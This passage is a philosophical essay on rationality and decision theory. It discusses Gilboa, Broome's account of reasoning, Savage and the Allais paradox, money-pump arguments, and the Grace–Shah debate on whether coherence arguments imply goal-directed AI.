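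Expected-utility maximisation is thus one defensible way to complete the rankings that the evidence supports, but the model contains no argument that would force an agent to choose it. An agent that wanted to adopt a single prior would still have to pick one, and the evidence about the urn does not favour 30 black balls over 12. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler say more generally that someone convinced they would like to be Bayesian gets no "self-help tools" for becoming one. Such an agent meets the first four requirements on the list above but not the fifth.

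None of this helps someone who makes the Allais choices. Allais's gambles have known probabilities, so they are constant acts, and the model imposes independence on both relations for constant acts. In effect, it assumes that the Allais choices would embarrass an agent but Ellsberg's would not. Gilboa and colleagues offer their axioms as a suggestion and say that whether a given axiom holds is an empirical question, to be settled by how far arguments convince people.

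### Agents that cannot follow the analysis

Gilboa raises the most obvious objection to his own definition. Two people make identical decisions that violate the same axiom, and someone explains the violation to both. One understands the axiom's logic, is embarrassed, and admits to having been irrational. The other misses the point, is not embarrassed, and so counts as rational under his definition. The 2010 paper has a similar case, in which an agent that cannot reason about mixtures may violate even the weak form of independence and still be subjectively rational.

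The condition that we must be able to converse with the agent rules out thermostats and rocks, but not the Tortoise, who converses well. Because he never feels uneasy, he could believe A, B and the negation of Z and still be rational on this definition. So could a mind with Yudkowsky's little gray man inside it, as long as the man always intervened before the mind felt embarrassed.

One could amend the definition to refer to what the agent would feel if it fully understood the analysis. That would deal with the slow learner, but we would have to say how to improve the agent's understanding without changing its dispositions, and the Tortoise's lack of understanding is itself the lack of a disposition. Different improvements could also produce agents with different reactions. Gilboa finds the definition useful because it identifies the behaviour we are likely to go on seeing after people have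 heard the theory. The amended definition would not do this, because an agent that cannot follow the analysis will go on behaving as before.

The definition therefore fails as an account of what "rational" ordinarily means, but it correctly predicts whether an argument will work on a particular agent today, both for the slow learner and for the Tortoise. Its flaw, even as a predictor, is that it groups agents that have not understood an axiom with agents that have understood and rejected it. If an agent has not understood the axiom, a better explanation might change its choices, and a more capable successor might choose differently. Neither a better explanation nor greater capability gives any reason to expect a change if the agent has understood the axiom and rejected it. In principle, the two cases are easy enough to tell apart. Before concluding from a refusal that an agent rejects independence,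 a tester can ask it to find the violation in a new pair of gambles that nobody has explained to it.

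## Can an agent reason its way into obeying an axiom it accepts?

Someone who accepts that preferences should be transitive, and sees that their own are not, still has to change them. John Broome thinks most writers on rationality skip this step. He complains that they describe what rationality requires and "think that they have finished their job". He suspects they assume that anyone who knows a requirement can reason their way to satisfying it.

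### Requirements and reasoning

Broome treats a rationality requirement as a condition on the attitudes a person has at one time. His examples in *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) include not having contradictory beliefs and not intending something you believe to be impossible. Such requirements usually govern a combination of attitudes. If you believe you ought to see a dentist but don't intend to, you could satisfy the requirement by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. The requirement doesn't settle which of these to do, or how to do it.

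Reasoning is a process that creates new attitudes. You call some of your attitudes to mind and find that another follows from them, guided by a rule whose application seems right to you. Someone planning a holiday might think, "Rather the sea than the mountains, and rather the mountains than home, so rather the sea than home." This thought is about holidays, not preferences. Similarly, a child can reason by modus ponens without a concept of belief. Broome also treats reasoning as something we do consciously, unlike the automatic processes that change our attitudes.

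### Why accepting the axiom is not enough

Suppose a person believes that rationality requires transitive preferences. To act on this belief by reasoning, they could try to adopt a rule that produces transitive preferences, such as the one in the holiday example. But they can use the rule only if its steps seem right to them, and believing that the rule would make them more rational doesn't make its steps seem right, just as believing that a joke would cheer you up doesn't make it funny. Nor can they reason their way to having the rule, because reasoning ends in an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, and a rule isn't an attitude. They could come to believe that they follow the rule, or intend to follow it, and still not make the inferences it calls for, like Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts an argument's premises but doesn't draw its conclusion.

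Alternatively, an agent might already have a more general rule that leads from "rationality requires me to have this attitude" to an intention to have it. Dietrich and colleagues describe two obstacles. First, decision theory rarely requires any particular attitude outright, because its axioms are mostly conditional and some concern attitudes that the agent must lack. Second, an agent can arguably intend to have an attitude only if it has some way to bring that attitude about. Broome doubts that people can directly bring about their own preferences, if a preference is a belief that one thing is better than another or a stronger desire for it. People can decide to go to the sea, for example, without being able to decide to find it better than the mountains.

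Broome allows a possible exception for broad preferences. You have a broad preference for x over y if you are in a state that would typically cause you to choose x when those are the only options. Some of these states are intentions, so you may be able to reason directly from "rationality requires this preference" to having it. Broome dismisses the concept as artificial, but it may be the only sense in which a simple trading program has preferences, so the obstacle could be smaller for some machines than for people.

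### A formal model

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden made these ideas precise in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (2019). A mental state consists of what an attitude is about and the type of attitude, such as (it is raining, belief) or (sea, home, preference). An agent's constitution, C, is the set of all its mental states at a given time. A requirement is the set of constitutions that satisfy it.

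A reasoning rule is a pair (P, c), where P is a set of premise states and c is a conclusion state. Applying the rule to a constitution C adds c if C contains everything in P, and otherwise leaves C unchanged. A reasoning system S is a set of such rules, and C|S is the constitution that results from applying them to C until they add nothing new.

Following Broome, the model allows rules to add attitudes but not remove them, and to use as premises only attitudes the agent has. So no rule can use the lack of a preference between two options as a premise for forming one, or reduce two conflicting beliefs to one.

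The model distinguishes three main kinds of requirement:

- A closedness requirement demands that an agent with all the states in some set P also has a certain state c.
- A consistency requirement forbids an agent to have all the states in some set F together.
- A completeness requirement demands that an agent has at least one of the states in some set U.

Each has a familiar counterpart for beliefs: believing what follows from your beliefs, not believing contradictions, and having an opinion on every question. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022) later developed this parallel in *Abstract Rationality* into a general correspondence between logical conditions on attitudes and the standard conditions of rationality.

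Here is how four conditions from decision theory fit the scheme.

| Condition | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Closedness | If you prefer the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home, you prefer the sea to home. |
| Acyclicity | Consistency | You do not prefer the sea to the mountains, the mountains to home and home to the sea. |
| Completeness | Completeness | You prefer the sea to the mountains, or the mountains to the sea, or are indifferent. |
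| Sure-thing principle | Closedness | If you prefer the sea to home assuming sun, are indifferent assuming rain, and think it may be sunny, you prefer the sea to home. |

### What reasoning can and cannot achieve

A reasoning system achieves a requirement if C|S satisfies it whatever constitution the agent starts with. Closedness requirements are too easy to achieve for this to be enough, because an agent that followed every possible rule would acquire every possible attitude and so satisfy them all. Dietrich and colleagues therefore also want reasoning to preserve consistency, which means never turning a consistent constitution into an inconsistent one. A constitution is consistent if an agent could have all the states in it, perhaps along with others, and be fully rational.

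For any theory of rationality, some reasoning system achieves all the theory's closedness requirements and preserves consistency. The proof uses one reasoning rule for each requirement, with the same premises and conclusion. If the agent's constitution is consistent, it is part of some fully rational constitution. That larger constitution satisfies every closedness requirement, so it already contains everything the rules could add. The agent's constitution therefore remains part of it, and so remains consistent, as the agent reasons.

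No reasoning system can bring an agent that violates a consistency requirement to satisfy it. Such a requirement forbids having all the states in some set F at once. An agent that starts with all of them still has them after reasoning, because reasoning only adds states.

An agent that reasons from the transitivity rule can end up contradicting itself. The cyclic agent from the money pump prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to home and home to the sea. If it starts to follow the rule, it infers from its first two preferences that it prefers the sea to home, although it still prefers home to the sea. Applying the rule to the other pairs gives it a preference for the mountains over the sea and for home over the mountains. Its preferences are now transitive, but they contradict each other on all three pairs, because it prefers each holiday to each of the others.

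An agent can satisfy a completeness requirement by following a rule that has no premises, such as "always come to prefer the sea to the mountains", but the rule can make its preferences inconsistent. If the agent already prefers the mountains to home and home to the sea, this rule gives it a cycle. The theorem is that no system that preserves consistency can achieve a completeness requirement if each state that would satisfy it could make a previously consistent constitution inconsistent. Almost any preference could do this.

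The same problem arises when an agent must have one of several attitudes only under certain conditions. Buridan's ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it cannot choose. Broome says the ass can reason to an intention to go left or an intention to go right, and is free to pick. Nothing in the model stops it from forming both intentions, and reasoning could not then remove either.

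The von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom also has this form, although the paper, which deals with choice under certainty, does not discuss it. The axiom requires some gamble between the sea and home to be exactly as good to you as the mountains, but it doesn't specify the probability. A rule that always supplied 0.6 would contradict the preferences of someone whose break-even point was 0.7. Independence, by contrast, is a closedness requirement once we state it separately for preference and indifference. So of the four axioms, Broomean reasoning can bring an agent to satisfy transitivity and independence but not completeness or continuity.

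Even this depends on how we write the axioms. Savage stated transitivity in terms of not preferring. If you do not prefer the sea to the mountains, and do not prefer the mountains to home, then you do not prefer the sea to home. Given the other standard conditions, this is equivalent to ordinary transitivity. But it requires anyone who prefers the sea to home to also prefer the sea to the mountains or the mountains to home, without specifying which. Reasoning that preserves consistency cannot bring an agent to satisfy transitivity in this form.

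### Is the result an artefact of the definition?

The proof for consistency requirements takes only a few lines because the model already assumes that reasoning can't remove attitudes. Other theories don't assume this. The AGM theory, the best-known formal account of belief revision, is largely about which beliefs to give up when new information conflicts with them. Dietrich and colleagues accept that the difficulty disappears if reasoning can start from or end in the absence of an attitude.

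Broome makes this restriction because people who try to reason a belief away seem to end up with another belief. Someone who believes both p and not-p might conclude "I ought not to believe p", which is a new belief about themselves, and may still believe p. Broome thinks automatic processes normally stop us from having contradictory beliefs.

Reasoning can help these processes along. It might undermine someone's grounds for an attitude, which then fades. An attitude may also need refreshing from time to time, and a new one can prevent this. For example, when you work out that the sun must be shining, your earlier belief that it is raining lapses. Or an explicit conclusion may displace an attitude that a person never consciously formed.

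I think the restriction is plausible for people, but whether an agent drops an attitude matters more than whether we call that "reasoning". If considering an argument reliably caused the right preference to disappear, a decision theorist would have little to complain about. The theorem does show that an agent can't lose a preference just by adding conclusions, and the axioms don't guarantee that it will lose the preference some other way.

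### How Savage changed his mind

Savage's response to the Allais gambles is a good test because he described how he changed his preferences. In Paris he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The algebra did not settle whether he should give up one of these preferences or his theory. He wrote that a person in this position must decide by reflection, and that "deduction will typically be of little relevance". Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, identifies this procedure with reflective equilibrium, the method in moral philosophy of testing a principle against judgements about particular cases and revising whichever seems less secure.

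Savage restated the gambles as the hundred-ticket lottery and considered only tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, both situations offer a choice between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the $500,000, and concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all.

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct this as four stages.

1. Savage brings his original preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 to the new layout.
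2. Looking at the tickets, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3 if he assumes that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11, and is indifferent if he assumes that it is between 12 and 100. He also thinks that it may well be between 1 and 11. He does not reason his way to the preference for Gamble 3. It is a matter of taste, and it comes to him automatically.
3. He reasons from these attitudes. Assuming tickets 1 to 11, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4. Assuming the other tickets, just as well one as the other. Maybe tickets 1 to 11. So, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.
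4. He now has two opposite preferences about the same pair of gambles, and the original one disappears.

The premises in the third stage are about tickets and gambles, not rationality, the sure-thing principle or Savage's own preferences. Savage believes that the sure-thing principle is a requirement, but he avoids Broome's objections by not reasoning from that belief. Instead, he uses a rule that corresponds to the principle and seems right to him.

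The fourth stage is a change that Savage noticed in his preferences, not a step of reasoning. He did not say how his preference for Gamble 4 went away, but elsewhere he described what happened when he noticed a cycle in his preferences. When he contemplated them side by side, he found that at least one was no longer a preference, "at any rate not any more". Dietrich and colleagues assume that the same thing happened with the gambles.

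### Why that preference and not the other?

Savage's old preference was a gut reaction, but the reasoning that led him to the new one also started from a gut reaction, his preference for $500,000 over the ten-in-eleven chance. So the fact that he reasoned his way to the new preference doesn't explain why it survived and the old one didn't. He hadn't misunderstood the choices at lunch either, since Allais had told him every prize and every probability.

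Savage said he had corrected an error, and compared it to one a car buyer might make. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and realises his mistake. In both cases, a difference looks smaller beside large numbers. A 90 per cent chance of nothing seems hardly worse than an 89 per cent chance, but one losing ticket seems much worse than none. Savage doesn't explain, though, why the comparison with small numbers is the correct one, rather than the man perhaps being too careful with small sums.

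Dietrich and colleagues think that Savage kept the new preference because he approved of the layout in which he had formed it. This would be natural, because his theory describes acts as assignments of consequences to states of the world, and the ticket table presents them that way. He still felt intuitively drawn to his original preferences.

Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other ways of allocating prizes to tickets fit Allais's probabilities equally well. For example, Gamble 4 could pay its $2,500,000 on tickets 91 to 100 instead of tickets 2 to 11, with the other gambles unchanged. Gambles 3 and 4 would then pay the same only on tickets 12 to 90. Setting those aside leaves 21 tickets, of which 11 pay $500,000 under Gamble 3 and the other 10 pay $2,500,000 under Gamble 4. Someone who looks at this layout will probably prefer Gamble 4, and the sure-thing rule will confirm that preference.

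Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious for this reason, which seems too harsh. If an agent cares only about prizes and their probabilities, it must rank Gambles 3 and 4 the same way in every layout, and Savage's table does reveal a conflict in its preferences. But Hagen's table reveals the same conflict. An agent could start there, conclude that it prefers Gamble 4, and then treat the preference it forms from Savage's table as the error. The layout affects which preference feels like the mistake, and the sure-thing principle doesn't determine which layout to use.

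### Teaching the axioms to somebody else

Savage's case shows that teaching can work, at least when people teach themselves. It also suggests that a teacher should spend less time arguing that rationality requires an axiom and more time presenting particular choices in a way that helps the pupil form the right premises and find it natural to reason from them. Gilboa's test is whether people want to change their choices after hearing the analysis. The test assumes that understanding a requirement can start some process of correction, but Dietrich and colleagues note that Gilboa doesn't describe that process.

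Suppose a pupil who has never studied decision theory makes the Allais choices. Her teacher shows her the tickets, and she agrees that they represent the gambles. She has the same conditional preferences as Savage, the sure-thing rule seems right to her, and she concludes that she prefers Gamble 3. This contradicts her original preference, so she has to give one up. If she gives up the new preference, the lesson has failed, although she made no mistake in reasoning. If she gives up the old one, it may come back the next time somebody describes the gambles by their probabilities. Savage was protected against both outcomes because he approved of the ticket layout, and we can't assume that she does.

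A pupil might also differ from Savage earlier on, by preferring the ten-in-eleven chance. Under the same rule, she would then keep Gamble 4 and give up Gamble 1. If she has no preference between two options, the teacher can't use his example to help her, because Savage never had to supply a missing preference.

### Which limits apply to software?

The claim that reasoning cannot remove attitudes is about conscious human reasoning, and it need not hold for software. A program that stores its preferences in a table can delete an entry as easily as add one, and it can check whether an entry is missing. So it could search for cycles and break them, or find two unranked options and rank them in a way that creates no cycle. The negative results about consistency and completeness don't apply to such a program.

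An artificial agent can also accept an axiom without following it as a rule. The trading program, for example, could explain the money pump but still lost money to it.

Software also has the problem of deciding which preference to change. Suppose an agent prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to the sea. Deleting the last preference ranks the sea first, deleting the first ranks the mountains first, and deleting the middle one ranks home first. The axioms allow all three rankings, so a repair routine needs a further rule, such as deleting the newest preference or the weakest. Two programs that accept the same argument could therefore repair the same cycle and end up with different rankings.

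A language model that reasons in writing is closer to Broome's human reasoner, because each step of its reasoning adds text. If it writes that it no longer prefers home to the sea, the earlier statement of that preference normally stays in its context, and its weights do not change. Whether its next choice follows the retraction or the old preference depends on how the network processes both. Similarly, in the fourth stage of Savage's change of mind, something other than explicit reasoning had to settle the matter.

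### Is self-editing a kind of reasoning?

Broome accepts that people can sometimes change their attitudes indirectly, by going to a hypnotist, undertaking a programme of self-persuasion or, in science fiction, taking a pill. Dietrich and colleagues add a more ordinary example. If you choose to browse in an expensive department store, you expose yourself to cues that will make you want luxury goods. You may have reasoned your way to deciding to go, but the resulting desire is not a conclusion of your reasoning.

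An AI that edits itself usually changes its preferences as a pill would, rather than by reasoning. Suppose it concludes that it ought not to prefer home to the sea, and runs a script that overwrites the preference or retrains it on examples of better choices. Its reasoning ends with the decision to run the script. The script could install the opposite preference just as easily, so the new preference doesn't follow from the AI's other attitudes by a rule that seems right to it.

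But a program can also change its own memory by reasoning. If it derives a preference for the sea over home from two other preferences and stores the result, writing to memory is how it carries out the inference, much as human reasoning changes the brain. On Broome's account, the test is whether the new attitude comes from the contents of the old ones by a rule that the agent itself follows. A deletion would fail this test however the program arrived at it, though a defender of belief revision would count some deletions as reasoning.

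The ability to edit preferences directly may matter more than the ability to reason. Broome doubted that people could go from believing "rationality requires this preference" to having it, because they have no direct way to give themselves a preference. An AI with write access to its own preferences would have a direct way. It could accept an argument for an axiom, form the intention to comply and carry it out, even if the corresponding rule never seemed right to it. An argument could therefore make such an AI coherent where it would leave a person convinced but choosing as before. The AI would still have to decide to make the edit using its existing preferences, including the one the edit would remove.

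## Does an agent with inconsistent preferences have its own reason to change them?

An agent deciding whether to change its preferences can rely only on the preferences it already has, including the faulty ones. A money pump may give it a reason to change them, because the trades lead to a loss that the agent itself minds. But the agent also wanted to make each trade, so it is not obvious which of its preferences it should use to decide.

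### The pizza pump

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza when a waiter starts making offers.

1. He offers her pineapple instead of mushroom for a penny, and she pays.
2. Before the pineapple slice arrives, he offers her onion instead, at no charge, and she accepts.
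3. He then offers her mushroom instead of onion, again at no charge, and she accepts.

She ends up with the slice she started with and one penny less. If she had refused every offer, she would have the slice and the penny, so she has followed a dominated strategy. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would have protected her. The loss can be time instead of money. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of time in taxis.

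The diner falls for this partly because she treats each offer as the last. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) thinks a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows all the offers in advance, since an agent can lose to someone better informed without being irrational. Suppose the waiter announces that he will offer a free swap from mushroom to pineapple, then a free swap to onion, and finally a swap back to mushroom for a penny. The diner can now reason backwards. If she were holding onion, she would pay the penny for mushroom. Accepting the onion therefore means ending up with mushroom and a penny less, and she prefers pineapple to that. So she takes the pineapple, refuses the onion and pays nothing.

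### A pump that foresight does not stop

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020), the waiter can still get the penny by putting the payment first. He again announces his offers in advance, but this time the bargaining ends as soon as the diner accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mushroom, a penny poorer | The waiter makes the second offer |
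| Second | Onion | The waiter makes the third offer |
| Third | Pineapple | Mushroom, with nothing to pay |

At the third offer she would take the pineapple, because she prefers it to mushroom. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with pineapple, and she prefers onion, so she would accept. This means that refusing the first offer would leave her with onion. She prefers mushroom to onion even if the mushroom costs a penny, so she pays. She has paid for a slice she already had and could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

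Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) described an earlier pump that also worked on agents that look ahead, by repeating offers they had turned down. Its weakness was assuming that the agent would trust itself to choose rationally even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Someone who has just made a mistake might reasonably expect to make another. In the newer pump, the choice that foresight recommends ends the bargaining at once, so a proof can do without that assumption. Suppose the diner could reach the third offer rationally. She would take the pineapple there, so by refusing the second offer she would have passed up onion for pineapple, which she likes less. That is irrational, so she can't reach the third offer rationally. Now suppose she could reach the second offer rationally. She would take the onion there, so by refusing the first offer she would have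 passed up mushroom, at a penny, for onion, which she likes less. That is irrational too, so she has to accept the first offer.

If her preferences stay the same when every option comes with an extra penny, a longer version of the sequence takes over $1,000,000 from her. Gustafsson doesn't think the amount matters, because paying anything at all for what you could have kept is enough for the argument. What it needs is the following:

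- The diner can reason backwards from the last offer, at least at points she can reach without an irrational choice.
- Only the options still ahead of her affect which choices are rational.
- If she prefers one thing to another, there is some cost, however small, at which she still prefers it.
- The sequence of offers could occur.
- If her preferences would force her into an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
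- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.

The argument also assumes that her preferences stay fixed. She might object that she would stop preferring mushroom to onion once she saw the trap. Gustafsson would welcome that, because she would then have learned the argument's lesson.

The fifth assumption makes the diner's chance of meeting such a waiter irrelevant to the argument. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. This protects the argument from the objection that nobody runs money pumps, but it also gives the diner a weaker motive to change her preferences. If she will never meet the waiter, she can learn from the argument that she is irrational and still not expect to lose a penny.

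### What about the trades she liked?

Grace defends a link between coherence arguments and goal-directed AI, but she has doubted that the money pump gives the agent a reason to change its preferences. The diner lost a penny, but she also got a series of topping changes that she liked, and she lost the penny only because she thought each change was worth making. It is unclear why she should change her preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

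Grace's apple example makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It starts with one apple, sells it for $2, and buys another for $1. It was indifferent to both swaps, and it now has an apple and a dollar. If we chain these indifferences together, an apple is exactly as good as an apple plus $1. The agent can lose the dollar in the same way, by selling the apple for $1 and buying another for $2.

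The agent can gain or lose any amount of money by repeating these swaps, without making a trade it minds. On a graph with apples on one axis and dollars on the other, each price gives a set of parallel lines that join combinations the agent regards as equally good. The two sets have different slopes, so their lines cross, and the agent can get from any point on the graph to any other by following a line from one set and then a line from the other.

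Inconsistency about the value of one good also spreads to others. If the agent values an apple at both $1 and $2, and a loaf of bread at $2, then it values the loaf at both two apples and one. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

Suppose becoming more consistent would save this agent $1 and becoming less consistent would cost it $1. Its chained comparisons imply that gaining a dollar, losing a dollar and no change are all equally good. The agent can truthfully call either change an improvement. Grace asks whether there is some reason coherence prevails, and would like an explanation that also applies to alien AI minds. She notices that people seem to get more coherent over time, but the argument so far doesn't explain why they should.

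### Can the preference for money decide it?

One reply is that the agent strictly prefers more money to less. It can compare an apple with an apple and a dollar directly, without a chain of swaps, and it prefers the option with the dollar. Gustafsson's argument relies on a preference of this kind, and he accepts that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it.

This reply works well for the pizzas. The diner's preference for money isn't part of the cycle, so giving it up would leave the cycle as it was. The waiter could just take something else she cared about, such as her time. To be safe without changing any of her preferences about pizza, she would have to stop caring about everything he could take, which would be much harder than giving up one preference about toppings.

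The apple case is different because the preference for money is part of the inconsistency. The agent holds that $2 is better than $1, that $1 is as good as an apple, and that an apple is as good as $2. Any two of these attitudes are consistent, but all three together are not. An agent that became indifferent between $1 and $2 could therefore keep both its prices for apples. Most people would never consider this, since they care far more about money, which buys much else that they want, than about what an apple is worth. But logic doesn't guarantee that other agents have the same priorities. If a program's apple prices were hard-coded and its preference for money was a weak learned tendency, it might lose the preference for money first.

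A better objection to Grace's example is that the chain depends on transitivity. From "$1 is as good as an apple" and "an apple is as good as $2" she infers that the agent is implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2. But this agent violates transitivity, so we can't assume that it draws the inference or is committed to the result. If it has only its separate comparisons, it simply prefers $2 to $1. The spread is real for an agent that does reason by transitivity, like the cyclic holidaymaker who began to follow the rule and came to prefer each holiday to each of the others. It is also real in the behaviour of an agent that accepts every swap it doesn't mind and never compares what it has now with what it started with.

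### Does the inconsistency stay local?

Grace isn't sure that all incoherent agents value everything equally, and thinks some might be incoherent only in a limited area. People are the best evidence for this. Someone with inconsistent beliefs about their family history doesn't therefore believe that the moon is made of cheese, and someone who puts two different prices on apples usually still cares about losing their house.

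Gustafsson gives an example of how narrow an inconsistency can be. You can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two and three, and when you can't taste a difference you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you prefer three. These preferences form a cycle, so in principle a waiter could charge you for a series of swaps that ends with the cup you started with. In practice you drink one cup, and the cycle doesn't affect your preferences about rent or holidays.

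If the inconsistency does stay local, Grace's agent can use its other preferences, including its preference for saving a dollar over losing one, to decide whether the inconsistent ones are worth fixing. Its reason to fix them is then only as strong as the loss is large. If the coffee drinker expects to lose a penny a year to unscrupulous waiters, and working out a consistent policy on sugar would take an afternoon, they should leave the cycle alone. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, allows that a superintelligent agent might also leave some failures of coherence unfixed because fixing them would not be worth it.

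An argument from losses is weakest when the inconsistency affects either everything or very little. In the first case, the agent may have no stable way to count the loss, and in the second, it can count the loss but may find it small.

### One thing valued in two ways

Some philosophers think this argument focuses too much on the money the agent could lose. They read money pumps and Dutch books as symptoms of a deeper fault, which is that the agent values the same thing in two different ways. They trace the idea to Ramsey, who objected that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were presented. On this reading, the exploitative trades only reveal the fault, which the agent would have even if nobody offered them.

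The apple example fits this reading exactly, because the agent has two prices for the same apple and which one it uses depends on how the question comes up. The pizza example fits less well. The diner compares toppings in pairs and may never have given any single slice a value of its own, in which case she doesn't value any slice in two different ways. To call her inconsistent on this reading, we would have to assume that preferences between two things must come from how good each one is separately, and someone with cyclic preferences has no reason to accept that.

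Even if the agent grants that her preferences are inconsistent, she can still ask what is wrong with that. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has raised this question about rationality in general, and he is sceptical that we have any reason to be coherent apart from whatever we get by being coherent. If you have contradictory beliefs, for example, your evidence presumably fails to support at least one of them, so you have a reason to give that one up. That reason comes from the evidence, and you don't need another that comes from the contradiction.

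For the diner, a reason of this sort might be that onions give her indigestion. That would be a reason to stop preferring onion to pineapple, which would break the cycle, but she would have that reason even without the cycle. If all three preferences are purely matters of taste, she may have no such reason. She would also become perfectly coherent by ranking the toppings in an order she found revolting. If coherence were worth having for its own sake, adopting that ranking would be some sort of achievement, and it is hard to see why she should want it.

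I don't think this scepticism refutes the argument, because many people, including Savage, dislike finding that their preferences conflict. For them, discovering the conflict may be reason enough to change their preferences. Others will ask what the inconsistency costs them, which returns us to the example of the penny.

### An agent that wanted the trades

The penny is a loss only if the diner cares about what she ends up with. She might instead have enjoyed being offered pizzas. Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, compares this to an airline boasting to a passenger that it has money-pumped them. The passenger isn't worried, because anyone who buys a return ticket pays to end up where they started, and most of them think the trip was worth it.

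Shah shows that this move is always available. Take any policy whatever, meaning a complete specification of what an agent does after each possible history of the world so far. Then define a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any agent that behaves differently scores less, so the policy maximises this utility function. For the diner, the function gives 1 to paying a penny when she is about to get mushroom, 1 to accepting onion next, and 1 to then accepting mushroom. Refusing the trades would have scored 0, so by this measure she lost nothing by trading with the waiter.

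This works because the description of the outcome now includes everything that happened. The first mushroom slice and the last are different outcomes, since the last comes after three trades, so the diner never completes a cycle. In Shah's other examples, a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A each maximise some utility function of this kind. Nobody can exploit either of them, but Shah thinks this is because it hardly makes sense to say that they have preferences.

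The construction makes "this agent maximises expected utility" an empty claim if we can choose the utility function after watching the agent. But it doesn't show that the diner wanted to be led in a circle. Grace argues in her reply to Shah that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise it, since coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent really has.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, objected that she had no account of preferences that didn't fall back on behaviour, and he didn't think anyone else had one either. He compared expected utility to health points, the measure of how close a video game character is to dying. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising them would run into problems.

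Grace distinguished an agent that weakly has goals, meaning that it takes some aspects of outcomes into account in some way, from one that pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She suggested that anything that weakly has goals has reason to become the second kind of agent. Shah thought this made sense but didn't know how strong the effect would be. He objected to an earlier step in the argument, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system has goals". Ngo replied that he didn't know what Grace's claim meant, so he couldn't call it false.

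### When the loss is real

Agents that care about resources or end results can't use the airline passenger's excuse. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange.

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice bought two oranges for four apples each, then sold one for two apples and the other for three. She now has three fewer apples than she started with and the same number of oranges. Since she wants more apples rather than fewer, we can tell that she has done badly without knowing how much she likes apples compared with oranges.

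In another example, a hospital administrator named Robert wants only to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. He could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. Suppose he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine. No single price for a life explains both decisions, because paying for the transplant means he will spend at least $1,000,000 to save a life, and turning down the machine means he won't spend even $34,000. If he bought the machine instead, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. More generally, setting aside projects too large for the remaining budget, if no single price fits his decisions, he could save more people with the same money.

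Grace's question has a good answer in Robert's case, because he approved both decisions as ways to save lives. When he sees that together they save fewer lives than he could have saved, he has no reason to defend them, and he can change his mind without caring about coherence. Alice is in the same position if she made her trades to have more fruit.

The diner's case is harder because she wants each pizza for its own sake. She has no further aim she could use to judge between her preferences, except money, which she also wants. So whether an agent has its own reason to change inconsistent preferences depends largely on whether they are means to something else. A system that buys and sells for profit has such a reason whenever its prices conflict, but a system with conflicting preferences about things it wants for their own sake might have only a weak one.

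Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is assuming Robert's goal, and that logic can't prove Robert must want to save lives. Shah doesn't dispute the argument given that goal. He is asking instead whether we can infer from intelligence alone that an agent wants any result at all.

### What counts as the same outcome?

The diner has another defence that doesn't require her to enjoy the trades. She could say that she prefers paying a penny for mushroom to having onion, but prefers onion to paying a penny for mushroom that she could have had free. These preferences let her turn down the waiter's first offer, so the pump fails.

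If an agent may divide outcomes as finely as it likes, it can explain away every apparent inconsistency, and axioms such as transitivity rule out nothing. But some fine distinctions are sensible. Gustafsson discusses Broome's example of someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but who prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic, but staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If staying at home to avoid a mountain is a different outcome from staying at home to avoid Rome, the preferences are consistent.

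Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so outcomes that differ in that respect count as different. Gustafsson amends the rule so that two outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. The amendment ensures that outcomes still count as different when they are so unlike each other that it might be irrational to prefer either one.

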